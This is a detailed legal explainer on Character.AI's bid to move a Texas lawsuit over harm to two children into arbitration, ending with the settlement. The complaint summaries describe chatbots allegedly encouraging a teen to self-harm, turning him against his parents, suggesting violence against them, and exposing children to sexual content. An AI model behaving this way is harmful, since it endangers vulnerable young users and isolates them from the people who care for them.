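# Character.AI's attempt to send the Texas teen self-harm lawsuit to arbitration

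## What was the Texas lawsuit about, and what had the children agreed to?

In December 2024 two Texas mothers sued Character.AI, a service where people exchange messages with AI chatbots, alleging that the chatbots had harmed their children. In March 2025 the company asked the court to send the claims to arbitration, a private process that replaces the judge and jury, because both children had accepted its terms of service when they opened accounts. The two sides then disputed whether a child's click on a sign-up screen could take such claims out of court.

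Character.AI is also the common name for Character Technologies, Inc., the company behind the service. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it after leaving Google, where they had worked on large language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's replies. In 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders. Users of the service talk to "characters", which may be historical or fictional figures or serve a purpose such as interview practice. They can also build and share their own.

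The court papers identify the families only by initials. One of the mothers, A.F., later attached the full complaint and the company's request for arbitration to her statement to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025).

### The complaint

A.F. sued on behalf of her son J.F., aged 17, and A.R. on behalf of her daughter B.R., aged 11. They filed on 9 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, as case No. 2:24-cv-01014. The defendants were Character Technologies and its two founders, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The claims belonged to the children, but minors cannot bring a lawsuit themselves, so the mothers appeared as their representatives. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had brought a similar suit against Character.AI that October after her son's death.

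The account below is the families'. The case settled before any court tried the allegations, and the company's lawyers maintained that the claims had no legal merit. Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review of the company's terms, dates the news of the settlement to 7 January 2026.

J.F. has high-functioning autism. His parents allowed no social media, limited his free screen time to two hours a day, and set Apple's parental controls to block any app with a rating above 12+. Character.AI carried a 12+ rating in Apple's store until July 2024, so he could install it without asking them. According to A.F., he began using it in about April 2023, at 15, and over the following months he withdrew from the family, lost twenty pounds, had panic attacks and became violent when his parents restricted his devices. She found the conversations on his phone that November. She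 alleges that the chatbots encouraged self-harm, discouraged him from seeking his parents' help, exposed him to sexual content and turned him against his family and church. (The complaint does include one conversation in which a character urged him to call a hotline. The lawyers treat it as an exception.)

Fortune (2025) reported a claim that a chatbot had suggested that killing the teen's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. That phrase is the lawyers' description of a message they reproduced as a screenshot. A.F. used the words "understandable response" when speaking to senators.

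The claims for B.R. are less detailed. A.R. alleges that an older child showed her daughter the app at a youth group when B.R. was nine, that B.R. used it for almost two years, and that it exposed her to sexualised conversations unsuited to her age. A.R. found out in October 2024. The company's lawyers pointed out that the complaint quotes no message that B.R. received.

The families' lawyers based the case on product law, arguing that Character.AI is a product with a defective design and that its replies are the company's own output rather than other users' speech. The second point matters because a US statute, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, shields online services from most liability for what other people post.

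There are ten counts, nine of them against the company and one, for aiding and abetting, against Google alone. Two are strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness: one for defective design and one for failure to warn. Two negligence claims cover the same ground on the footing that the defendants were careless, and a third rests on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. The other four allege:

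- collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent, contrary to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act
- intentional infliction of emotional distress
- unjust enrichment from the children's data
- deceptive trade practices under Texas law

The mothers asked for a jury trial, compensation for suffering and medical costs, and punitive damages. They also asked the court to order the company to take the service offline until it had fixed its defects, warn parents that it was unsuitable for minors, and delete models built with improperly obtained data. They did not specify a total for damages, but pleaded that more than $75,000 was at stake, the threshold for bringing this kind of dispute between citizens of different states in federal court.

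The families' lawyers also expected the company to invoke its terms of service. They wrote in the complaint that neither mother had any agreement with the company, that any agreement with the children was void as unconscionable or against public policy, and that each mother, on her child's behalf, cancelled any agreement the child had made.

### Arbitration and the contracts of minors

In arbitration, a paid private arbitrator decides the dispute, and the decision binds both sides. There is no jury, and hearings are usually private. A court can set the decision aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or evident bias, and rarely for an ordinary mistake of law. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), submitted through her lawyers, A.F. said the process is secretive, favours the companies that impose it, and allows no appeal. She conceded that it could be quicker, with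 lower legal costs.

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements as enforceable as other contracts. A person resisting arbitration can still raise ordinary contract defences, such as fraud, duress or being under age. In a case about another app's terms of service, the New York State courts quoted the Supreme Court on the "liberal federal policy favoring arbitration agreements". Under the Act, a defendant can ask a court to enforce the agreement (a motion to compel arbitration) and to pause the lawsuit in the meantime (a stay). Character.AI asked for both on 10 March 2025.

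Ordinarily a judge decides whether an arbitration agreement is valid and covers the dispute. A delegation clause gives that decision to the arbitrator. Suppose a user objects that she was too young to agree. A judge would normally rule on the objection, and the case would stay in court if she was right. Under a delegation clause, she may have to argue the point to an arbitrator instead. Character.AI's motion relied heavily on such a clause.

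It also relied on the difference between void and voidable contracts. A void contract never has legal force, while a voidable one stands until the person the law protects cancels it. A minor's contract is generally voidable in Texas and in California, whose law the terms selected. This rule benefits minors because they can cancel the contract (lawyers call this disaffirmance), but the adult party cannot walk away from a bargain that suits the child.

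The written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee describe the law more broadly, stating that nobody can enforce a contract against a person under 18 in Texas and many other states. That is roughly right once the minor has cancelled the contract. Until then, the contract exists, and the company's view is that any delegation clause in it exists too.

### The two sign-ups

In its motion, the company reconstructs how each child opened an account, using a sworn declaration from Andy Nahman and pictures of the sign-up screens. The families' lawyers confirmed that these were the accounts at issue.

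| | J.F. | B.R. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account opened | 1 July 2023 | 19 August 2024 |
| Age at the time | 15, by his mother's account | 10 or 11 |
| How the child accepted | Ticked a box stating agreement to the terms | Pressed "Join" or "Continue" beside a notice that doing so meant agreement |
| Link to the terms | In blue, directly above the box | In blue or bold, directly above or below the button |
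| Personal details | False name, disguised email address | No name |
| First use, according to the complaint | About April 2023 | Almost two years before October 2024 |
| When the mother found out | November 2023 | October 2024 |

J.F.'s tick is the stronger form of acceptance, because its only purpose was to agree. B.R. pressed a button she would have needed to press anyway, and the notice made pressing it count as agreement. The pictures show what any new user would have seen on the website or in the app on those dates, not what either child did, and the motion does not specify which of the two each child used. The plaintiffs did not deny in their complaint that the children had gone through these steps.

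The account dates do not match the complaint, which puts J.F.'s first use about three months before his account was created and B.R.'s well over a year before hers. The complaint also describes both children as downloading the app, yet the company released its mobile app only on 23 May 2023, after J.F.'s supposed start and about seventeen months before A.R. discovered her daughter's use. The company suggested that the children might have used the service before creating accounts, or had other, undisclosed accounts. Earlier use without an account is plausible, because the families' lawyers themselves wrote that people could reach the service online without one, but that would not explain a download before the app existed.

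### The terms

Character.AI has had an arbitration clause in every version of its terms since its public launch. The versions that the two children accepted share the same core wording, which sends all disputes that "have arisen or may arise" between the user and the company to "final and binding arbitration, rather than a court". The company could use the words "have arisen" to argue that the clause also covered use before the sign-up date.

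The arbitration follows the Streamlined Rules of JAMS, a private firm that supplies arbitrators and administers cases. Under the delegation clause, "All issues are for the arbitrator to decide", including the scope and enforceability of the arbitration agreement. Users give up a jury trial and the right to join a class action. They may still complain to government agencies, and may take an individual claim to small claims court if it qualifies. The small claims exception was of little use to these families, who had pleaded at least $75,000, far more than those courts handle.

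A note at the top of the terms announced the arbitration clause, and the company called this conspicuous notice. The parents called the clause "buried", according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). Both descriptions are partly right, because the note was hard to miss for anyone who opened the terms, but a child could sign up without following the link to them.

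The wording of the clause had changed little by May 2026. The version from that month recorded in ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* has the same sentence on disputes and the same small-claims exception, and adds that JAMS will select the arbitrator.

Whether J.F. could have opted out is less clear. The company filed five versions of its terms with the motion, as Exhibits A to E, and identified Exhibit C as the one J.F. accepted and Exhibit E as B.R.'s. The motion quotes both at length without mentioning an opt-out. Terms.Law found an opt-out in the terms of 27 August 2025, which let a user keep the right to sue by sending an email within 30 days of first agreeing. That version postdates J.F.'s sign-up by more than two years, so it doesn't show what he accepted. The omission from the motion is weak evidence that his version had no opt-out, because a company defending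 its clause would normally want to mention one.

An opt-out would probably have made no practical difference, because only the children could have sent the email within 30 days of signing up. J.F.'s 30 days would have ended on 31 July 2023, three months before his mother found the app on his phone. B.R.'s would have ended on 18 September 2024, and her mother learned of the account in October.

The terms include a liability cap, which limits how much a successful user can recover and is separate from the arbitration clause, which determines who decides the claim. In the terms that ConductAtlas captured in 2026, the limit is $100 or the amount the user has paid the company, whichever is greater. Terms.Law found the same formula in the August 2025 version. A user who never paid could recover at most $100, however serious the injury, and one who paid $10 a month for a year could recover at most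 $120.

The evidence that the version J.F. accepted included a liability cap is weaker. A.F. told senators that the contract capped the company's liability at $100, a figure that became disputed, and she cited the company's motion. The body of that motion discusses arbitration throughout but never mentions a cap. ConductAtlas notes that the enforceability of a cap varies by jurisdiction. The mothers had also disaffirmed the children's entire agreements, which, if valid, cancelled any cap along with the arbitration clause.

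## How did Character.AI argue that a child's claims belonged in arbitration?

The motion of 10 March 2025 did not rely on the liability cap. A.F. gave senators the motion without the versions of the terms that the company had filed alongside it, so they could not use it to check her $100 figure. The company had little reason to bring up the cap at this stage, because the motion was about who would decide the case and a cap matters only once a user has won. Mentioning it would also have helped the families argue that the terms were unfair.

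Character.AI's lawyers tried to leave the judge very little to decide. Under the rulings of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that binds federal judges in Texas, a judge normally decides whether the parties made an arbitration agreement and whether it covers the claim. If the agreement has a delegation clause, the judge decides only whether an agreement exists and whether the clause actually delegates questions to the arbitrator. The arbitrator decides everything else. The company therefore needed to show that the children's age did not affect whether an agreement existed.

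### The children's acceptance and their mothers' role

The terms selected California law, but Character.AI accepted that Texas law probably governed whether a contract existed, because a choice-of-law clause has no force until there is a contract. It said the two states' rules are much the same. Texas courts ask whether an online service gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the arbitration term and whether the user clearly agreed. The company cited decisions enforcing agreements made by ticking a box, as J.F. did, and by clicking a button beside a notice, as B.R. did.

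The families' complaint hardly contested this. It referred to agreements that the defendants "may claim to have" with the children, and cancelled them. The company read that as an acknowledgement that agreements might exist. That reading is fair, but the complaint did not admit that any agreement did exist. The bigger problem for the families was that they offered no competing account of the sign-ups. In an earlier case against StockX, a resale site for rare sneakers, four users denied accepting updated terms but produced no evidence, and the appeals court held them to those terms.

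Character.AI argued that it didn't matter that neither mother had an agreement with the company, because the mothers were nominal plaintiffs and the children were the real parties. It relied on *S.T.G. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2024), a case about the game Fortnite in which the Southern District of California sent minors' claims to arbitration even though a guardian had brought them. It also cited a Texas ruling that held a dead person's representative to an arbitration agreement that person had made.

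This part of the motion was strong because the complaint describes each mother as suing "in a representative capacity". A parent suing for her own losses would be harder to bind. In *Dunn v. Activision Blizzard, Inc*, a case in the Eastern District of Arkansas, parents sued over their son's alleged addiction to video games, partly on their own behalf. In September 2024 the judge held the mother to the terms of one publisher, Electronic Arts, but only because the accounts used her email addresses and birthdate, which gave the publisher reason to think she had authorised them. He only paused the father's claims. Character.AI had no comparable evidence about A.F. or A.R., but it did not need any because neither was suing for herself.

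### Why an arbitrator would decide the question of age

A judge will enforce a delegation clause only if there is "clear and unmistakable" evidence that the parties wanted an arbitrator to settle such questions. The company argued that the words "All issues are for the arbitrator to decide" met that standard. It applied those words first to the families' claim that the agreements were unconscionable or against public policy, and then to the children's age.

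On age, Character.AI relied mainly on *K.F.C. v. Snap Inc* (2022), a case about Snapchat. K.F.C. joined at 11 by lying about her age, and later sued Snap under an Illinois law on biometric data. She argued that a judge must find a contract before ordering arbitration and that a child cannot make one, so her case had to stay in court. Judge Easterbrook agreed that a judge must first find a contract, but held that a child can make one. In Illinois a child's contract is voidable, so she can confirm it when she comes of age and claim its benefits. If she can confirm it later, it must already exist. Her youth was therefore a defence against enforcement, and under Snap's delegation clause, defences went to the arbitrator. The same reasoning applied easily to Texas and California, where minors' contracts are also voidable.

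Easterbrook was following *In re StockX Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), a data-breach lawsuit in which two of the eight named plaintiffs were minors. Judge Guy held that their age did not mean an agreement "was never concluded", and left the arbitrator to rule on their defence that they were minors. Character.AI told the Texas court that "every Court of Appeals to address the issue" had reached this result, but it cited only two, and the StockX judges had split two to one.

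Judge Karen Nelson Moore, dissenting in StockX, began with *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that the labels "void" and "voidable" do not determine who hears a challenge to a contract. She wrote that the majority accepted that rule but then relied on Michigan cases calling minors' contracts voidable. She also argued that holding a child to the delegation clause of a contract she has cancelled gives that clause more force than any other term. Easterbrook answered the first objection by reading *Buckeye* as being about whether an existing contract is valid, which leaves state law to determine whether a contract exists. That reading is reasonable, but it does not answer her second objection.

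Neither decision bound a federal judge in Texas, so the company turned to a binding Fifth Circuit precedent about mental capacity. John Brown had a severe intellectual disability from birth, and a lender had obtained his signature by printing his name on paper for him to copy. The trial judge found the loan contract void and refused to order arbitration. In *Primerica Life Insurance Co. v. Brown*, Judge Jones (2002) reversed that ruling because Brown's incapacity was a defence to the whole contract, not a specific challenge to its arbitration clause. Judge James Dennis agreed with the result but wrote that he could not conceive of a way to enforce the contract against Brown. He also declined to join the majority's broader remarks because the court had not settled who decides whether a contract ever existed. If the Fifth Circuit would send even Brown's defence to an arbitrator, the company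 could reasonably expect the same result for a 15-year-old who had ticked a box.

Other courts have rejected *Primerica*. In *Spahr v. Secco*, the Tenth Circuit (2003) held that a judge should decide whether a man with Alzheimer's disease had been capable of agreeing. The Texas Supreme Court sided with the Tenth Circuit in *In re Morgan Stanley & Co., Inc*, where Justice Medina (2009) wrote that other courts and scholars had "roundly criticized" *Primerica* and that Texas judges need not follow it. Character.AI cited neither decision. As Justice Nathan Hecht noted in his *Morgan Stanley* dissent, federal courts in Texas must still follow the Fifth Circuit, so who decides the question depends on whether the case is in state or federal court.

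The mothers had filed in federal court. A state judge might have decided the question of age instead of sending it to an arbitrator, although *Morgan Stanley* concerned dementia and may not extend to minors. The defendants, all based in California, could probably have moved a state case to federal court anyway.

### Cancelling the whole contract

The families' complaint pointed to the children's ages, and each mother also used it to cancel, on her child's behalf, "any and all alleged 'agreements'" with the company "in their entirety". That might seem to cover the delegation clause too.

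The company answered with *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), in which an employee claimed that his arbitration agreement was unfair. The Supreme Court treated the delegation clause as a separate agreement inside the larger one and held that a judge must enforce the clause unless someone challenges it specifically. The employee had objected, for example, to limits on gathering evidence. To keep that objection in court, he would have had to show that the limits made it unfair to arbitrate whether the agreement was enforceable, not just to arbitrate his discrimination claim.

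Character.AI applied this rule to the Texas complaint. It argued that because the mothers had rejected everything, they had not challenged the delegation clause specifically, so the arbitrator had to decide whether the cancellation was effective.

More careful drafting might not have helped. The minors in StockX argued that their age independently invalidated the delegation clause, but Guy found that they had "simply recycled" their case against the whole contract. Moore replied with reasoning from *Spahr*. Someone can be deceived about one clause and not the rest, but being too young to agree affects the whole contract, so a child can never raise a challenge specific to one clause. That is a serious objection. The majority answered that *Rent-A-Center* demands a specific challenge even when the same flaw affects every part of a contract equally, which follows the Supreme Court's wording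 closely but sets children a test they cannot pass.

The families may have found it slightly easier to challenge the delegation clause in Texas. Moore listed decisions, including a brief 2013 Fifth Circuit ruling, in which judges considered an argument against a delegation clause even though the same argument also attacked the rest of the agreement. The mothers' complaint did not make such an argument because it never named the delegation clause.

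By March 2025, several trial judges had accepted Character.AI's position that an arbitrator should decide the question of age, in cases about video games. In *Dunn*, a boy was nine or ten when the first account was opened with a 1989 birthdate, and his parents later cancelled the agreement. The Eastern District of Arkansas held in a few lines that the delegation clause left the cancellation to an arbitrator. The company also cited rulings involving Roblox and Fortnite. Most recent case law supported its position on who should decide, and the appeals court whose precedent governed the case had tended to favor that position since 2002.

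### The fallback: keeping the benefits

The company added an argument in case the judge decided to rule on the cancellations himself. Quoting the Texas Supreme Court's *Dairyland County Mut. Ins. Co. of Texas v. Roman* (1973), it said a minor cannot keep what a contract gives him "while repudiating its obligations". It argued that the children had used the chatbots and wanted to keep using them, so they could not cancel the terms that came with the service.

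This was the weakest part of the motion. In *Dairyland*, a minor was suing to collect under a car insurance policy, and the dispute was over whether he had to notify the insurer, as the policy required. The rule came from an earlier life insurance case, in which the Texas Commission of Appeals (1943) refused to let a beneficiary claim the proceeds of a policy while rejecting a warranty in it. In *First State Bank of Oakwood v. Edwards*, also in Texas, a young borrower still had one of the mules and $12.50 from the transaction, and the court said he could not both keep them and cancel the debt. The claimants in these cases were either demanding money that the contract promised or holding property they could return.

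J.F. and B.R. were suing over injuries, and none of the ten counts in their complaint is for breach of contract. Nor were they holding on to a benefit of the contract. They had no way to return their conversations, and the complaint denies that the conversations were a benefit. To decide whether the children had kept a benefit, the judge would have had to take a view on whether the service had harmed them, which was the subject of the lawsuit.

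A Texas appeals court ruled on a more similar case in 2014. A minor was hurt while working at a fast-food restaurant, and her employer tried to enforce the arbitration agreement she had accepted with the job. The trade reporter Joey Berlin wrote that the court let her cancel the agreement and continue her injury lawsuit. In the blog post *TX Court Puts Agreement in Fryer*, DePaolo (2014) adds that filing the lawsuit may not have been enough to cancel the agreement, but opposing the employer's request for arbitration was.

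In *PAK Foods Houston, LLC v. Garcia* (2014), the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals let an injured minor disavow an arbitration agreement. A dissenting judge raised much the same objection as Character.AI, asking whether a minor may "receive the benefits of employment" and then disavow the agreement. The decision did not bind a federal judge, but it came from a Texas court applying Texas contract law, and Character.AI did not mention it in its motion.

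For online services, the company relied on *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2015). Minors had kept using Facebook after suing it, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that this showed "an intention not to disaffirm the contract". Character.AI had weaker evidence of continued use. It reported that someone had opened B.R.'s account as late as 31 December 2024, three weeks after the lawsuit began, but did not identify who. It may have been B.R., or a parent or lawyer looking for evidence. The company had no evidence that J.F. had used the service after the filing. It suggested that he might have other accounts, and otherwise relied on the complaint's statement that "he will access C.AI the first chance he gets."

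That sentence means something different in context. The complaint says that J.F.'s parents had locked his iPad in a safe and given him a phone without apps, and that he refused to unlock the iPad for them. It attributes the refusal to "addictive behavior" and his attachment to the chatbots, and cites his determination to return as a reason weaker remedies would not protect him. The company quoted the complaint more selectively on B.R., telling the court that she seeks out the service "at every opportunity". In the complaint, those words end a sentence alleging that the product had encouraged a "behavioral dependency" that caused her to seek it out, despite her mother's attempts to stop her.

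The lawyers anticipated this reply. In a footnote, they wrote that the arbitrator should decide the disputed question of addiction, and that even an addicted minor cannot cancel a contract and keep its benefits. The second point does not help much with J.F., because wanting to use a service again is not the same as keeping something from it. Letting a child's wishes defeat a cancellation his mother made for him is also a problem, because the law lets minors cancel contracts to protect them from their own poor judgement about what to agree to. If the families were right about the addiction, the company would have been using that injury to hold J.F. to the contract.

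The children also could not have ratified the contracts by continuing to chat. Under the Texas rule that DePaolo quotes from *PAK Foods*, a minor can ratify a contract only after reaching adulthood, and both children were still minors. In the Snapchat case, Snap argued that K.F.C. had ratified its terms by continuing to use the app, and Easterbrook left that question to the arbitrator too. Under that decision, which was Character.AI's best authority, the judge had reason to consider the children's later use only if he had already rejected the company's main argument.

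### Pausing the case and the threat of an appeal

If the judge ordered arbitration, the company wanted the whole lawsuit paused, including the claims against Google and the founders. It called those claims "entirely derivative" and said it would suffer if the other defendants litigated the same issues without it. That description fits the count accusing Google of aiding and abetting better than it fits the allegation that Google itself broke laws protecting minors.

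Google and the founders filed their own motion the same day. According to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025), they asked for arbitration under Character.AI's terms, quoting the words that cover disputes "between you and Character.AI". Those words do not mention Google or the founders, so these defendants needed a further legal ground for relying on a contract between other parties.

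In the last request of its motion, Character.AI asked the judge to pause the case even if the judge denied everything else. It cited section 16 of the Federal Arbitration Act and *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023). A party in federal court usually has to wait until a case ends to appeal, but section 16 allows an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to order arbitration. In *Coinbase*, the Supreme Court held that the trial court must pause the case while that appeal is pending.

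Either ruling would stop the case against the company, but the families had no equivalent protection if they lost. K.F.C. could appeal at once because her judge had dismissed her lawsuit. In *Smith v. Spizzirri* (2024), however, the Supreme Court ruled that a judge who finds that a dispute belongs in arbitration must pause the lawsuit rather than dismiss it if a party asks, and Character.AI had asked. A paused case has not ended, so the mothers would ordinarily have had to finish the arbitration before they could appeal.

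A.F. told senators that the company had made clear the families would be "stuck in appeals for years" if they did not agree to arbitrate. A single appeal may not have taken years, since K.F.C.'s took about nine months from the trial judge's order to the ruling. But a further request to the Supreme Court would have added to the delay, and J.F. was already 17.

The families opposed arbitration when the two sides' lawyers spoke by video on 5 March, but by 25 March they had partly given way. MLex reported that, in a response to Google's motion, they still maintained that the arbitration clause could not bind children, but said the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy left them "no practical choice" except to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause was enforceable. They had conceded the point on which Character.AI's case law was strongest, but could still argue to the arbitrator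 that the children had cancelled their contracts.

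## What happened in the arbitration, and what did the mother tell the Senate?

The families' concession left the judge little to decide. In April 2025 Roy Payne, a magistrate judge in Marshall, Texas, granted the requests for arbitration from Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the lawsuit went on hold. According to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025), his brief written order cited only "reasons orally assigned", meaning reasons he had given aloud.

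Payne's written order doesn't explain his decision, so it gives other courts no reasoning to follow. He may have accepted that the delegation clause left the question of the children's age to an arbitrator, or he may have acted only on the families' agreement to arbitrate. The order also doesn't explain why he let Google and the founders rely on a contract between other parties.

A.F. later told senators that Character.AI "forced us into an arbitration". In her written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, she said the family "had to submit" because the company could have appealed if the judge had refused its request, causing an even longer delay. The two accounts are consistent, since the company asked for the order and the families stopped resisting to avoid that delay.

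### A public ruling in Florida

About four weeks after Payne's order, Megan Garcia won a ruling in her own case against the same defendants. Judge Anne Conway signed the decision on 20 May 2025, and *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court dockets, summarises it (Moen, 2026). The defendants had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim, and that the app was not a product. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and dropped Alphabet from the case, but let the other claims go ahead.

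Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age verification, rather than ideas expressed in conversations. The Texas families had built their case on the same product argument. Conway's ruling would not have bound a Texas judge, but it would have helped the families, who could not use it while their case was on hold.

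The two cases also differed in whether Character.AI could immediately appeal an early loss. In Garcia's case, the company needed Conway's permission, because a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal after losing a motion to dismiss, according to FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the company's request. Garcia could therefore continue her case after winning that ruling. In the Texas case, the company could have immediately appealed a refusal to order arbitration, and the families' case would have been paused during the appeal.

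It is unclear whether Character.AI sought arbitration in Florida. The main defence arguments that Moen lists from Conway's ruling concern speech, product law and Google's role, not the terms of service, but the company might have raised arbitration at another point. Part of that case would have been harder to send to arbitration anyway, because Garcia sued on her own behalf as well as for her son's estate.

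Some evidence can stay private even in open court. Garcia told senators that her lawyers had seen messages her son wrote in the minutes before his death, but that she could not see them because Character.AI claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

### The arbitration, by A.F.'s account

Most of what is known about how the Texas arbitration was conducted comes from A.F. She described it to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, and again some weeks later in answers to written questions from Senator Cory Booker. Her lawyers, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project and Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, signed those answers. Jain was also one of Garcia's lawyers. Arbitration is private, so there is no public transcript to check A.F.'s account against.

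According to A.F., the family filed the arbitration to try to void the contract, and Character.AI then "refused to participate". In her written answers, she says more narrowly that the company "delayed payment of arbitrator fees". A company can stall an arbitration it asked for by withholding its share of the fees. But A.F. also says that Character.AI used the arbitration to question her son under oath, so it can't have stayed out of the process altogether.

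Her most serious complaint about the process concerns that questioning, called a deposition. J.F. was living in a residential treatment centre, where staff monitored him constantly to keep him alive. She says that the company compelled him to testify against the advice of his mental health team, and that this traumatised him again. According to the written answers, its lawyers then asked him "no more than ten minutes' worth of questions".

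Character.AI may have had a legitimate reason to question J.F., because its fallback argument depended on whether he had kept using the service. The company also suggested in its own papers that he might have other accounts, and only he could answer some of these questions. But if the lawyers needed only ten minutes, they could perhaps have got the same information from a written statement. A.F. felt that the process "was being used to abuse us".

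She also objected to how companies choose arbitrators, writing that the defendant "typically" selects one. That doesn't match Character.AI's terms, at least the May 2026 version that ConductAtlas recorded, which let JAMS choose the arbitrator. But Character.AI chose JAMS, so JAMS may have a reason to keep the company as a customer.

### The hearing

A.F. first spoke publicly about the case when she testified as "Jane Doe" before the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Republican Josh Hawley chaired the subcommittee, and Richard Durbin was its senior Democrat. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), shows that she took an oath alongside Garcia and Matthew Raine, a California father who blamed ChatGPT for his son's suicide.

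Most of her testimony was about J.F. and the effect on the family. She said he had been in a mental health facility for six months, and that she and her husband had spent two years wondering whether he would reach his 18th birthday. When they first took him to a psychologist, she said, they were told that a chatbot "isn't real". She told senators that she wasn't against AI but wanted safety testing, outside certification and access to the courts instead of "closed arbitrations".

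Hawley displayed some of the messages on posters. In one, a character brought up self-harm as if sharing a secret, and in another a character discouraged J.F. from showing his parents his injuries. A.F. said he had never harmed himself before. When she found the messages about six months later, she said, their timing matched the first cuts she had seen. This supports her belief that the chatbot prompted him but does not rule out other causes, and no expert or opposing lawyer tested her account of the timing at the hearing.

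The senators who spoke about her case were sympathetic and angry, including about the arbitration, which Durbin, a former trial lawyer, called "hideous". He was planning a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm caused by their systems, and said giving victims "a day in court" was the quickest way to change the companies' behaviour. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, compared the chatbots to a car with defective brakes and rejected the argument that they were a service rather than a product.

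Hawley said senators had invited company representatives, though he named only Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. None testified at the hearing, so nobody was there to challenge what A.F. said about Character.AI.

### The disputed $100

In both her written statement and her opening remarks, A.F. said that the contract capped Character.AI's liability at $100. Hawley described the cap as an offer, asking whether she had said that the company tried to force her into arbitration and "then offered you 100 bucks". She replied, "That's correct." When he repeated that the company "offers you 100 bucks", she said yes again, but immediately went on to explain why J.F. had entered the facility. Durbin then called it outrageous that the company "would suggest 100 dollars" for what she had been through.

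Character.AI denied making any such offer, and A.F.'s lawyer said the figure came from the liability cap. A company can rely on a cap without proposing a settlement.

A.F.'s prepared testimony supports only the cap, not an offer. Hawley introduced the word "offered", and A.F. accepted it during an emotional exchange about her son's treatment. Her later written answers mention neither an offer nor the figure, although Booker's question referred to attempts to silence her through "forced arbitration and settlements". She most likely agreed with a loose paraphrase of her testimony.

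### The arbitrator's decision

On 16 September, A.F. did not mention any ruling from the arbitrator. On 1 October, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025) that one of the two families had told the court of a partial award and asked it to lift the stay. A partial award settles only some of the questions in an arbitration. A.F.'s written answers describe a decision about her son, which shows that the successful family was hers.

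The court agreed within three weeks. *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 21 October 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had lifted the stay on one minor's claims.

The accounts differ on what the arbitrator decided. A.F. wrote that the clause "was not enforceable against my son". Mealey's reported that, according to the plaintiff, the arbitrator had found the claims to be "outside the arbitration provision". Those would normally be different rulings. The first means that J.F. was not bound by the clause, presumably because of his age. The second means that the clause did not cover this kind of dispute, though he might still be bound by it.

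A.F.'s account of the reasoning is more likely to be right. The families had agreed to submit the question of enforceability, and she said they began the arbitration to void the contract. A ruling on scope would also be surprising, since the clause covered all disputes between the user and the company. Her answers also describe the result as a finding that the claims "were not subject to arbitration", which fits either ruling. This may explain the confusion, since a reporter could easily have summarised similar wording in the family's court filing as a point about scope. Neither account quotes the award, so this is an inference.

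If the reasoning behind the decision applied only to the arbitration clause and not to the whole contract, Character.AI could still have invoked the cap in court.

There is no public report of a decision for or against B.R. The October reports concern one family and one child, so the stay on her claims apparently remained in place. Her age is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, because she was younger than J.F. when she signed up. Her arbitration may have been on a separate timetable, or the arbitrator may have wanted to know more about the account's use after the lawsuit began.

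A.F. wrote that arbitration had stalled the case "for almost a year" and that the family would return to court at the point where it would otherwise have started. She was counting from the complaint. The delay was a little over seven months when counted from the company's motion in March to the lifting of the stay in October. That was still a real loss of time in a district she described as known for moving quickly through the exchange of evidence.

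Even so, agreeing to arbitrate was probably the right decision. If Payne had ruled for the families in April, an appeal as quick as K.F.C.'s would have lasted into early 2026, and the appeals court's precedent favoured the company. The finality of arbitration, which A.F. criticised, also helped her, because it made the award harder for Character.AI to challenge than a judge's refusal to order arbitration would have been.

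### Settlement, bankruptcy and dismissal

A.F. expected the return to court to give the public "greater transparency" about the defendants' conduct. The case was back in court for about eleven weeks before news of a settlement. In October 2025, Character.AI also announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, as Fortune (2026) reported. This partly met the mothers' request to the court, though they had wanted the whole service offline until the company fixed it.

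On 7 January 2026, the parties in Garcia's case told the Florida court that they had reached a mediated settlement in principle. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies had also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. It said the filings did not disclose the terms, which judges still had to approve. Law360's page on the Texas lawsuit, *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*, lists the settlement among its news about the case. Nearly a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center promised in a joint statement to keep working together on youth safety (ABC 17 News).

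After the parties agreed in principle to settle, the Florida court closed Garcia's case straight away but gave them 90 days to complete the deal or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The wider deal took about nine months to complete. Moen found an explanation in the New York plaintiff's court papers, which describe her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants". A California probate court approved that settlement in July 2026, and a referee approved the individual agreements on 11 October.

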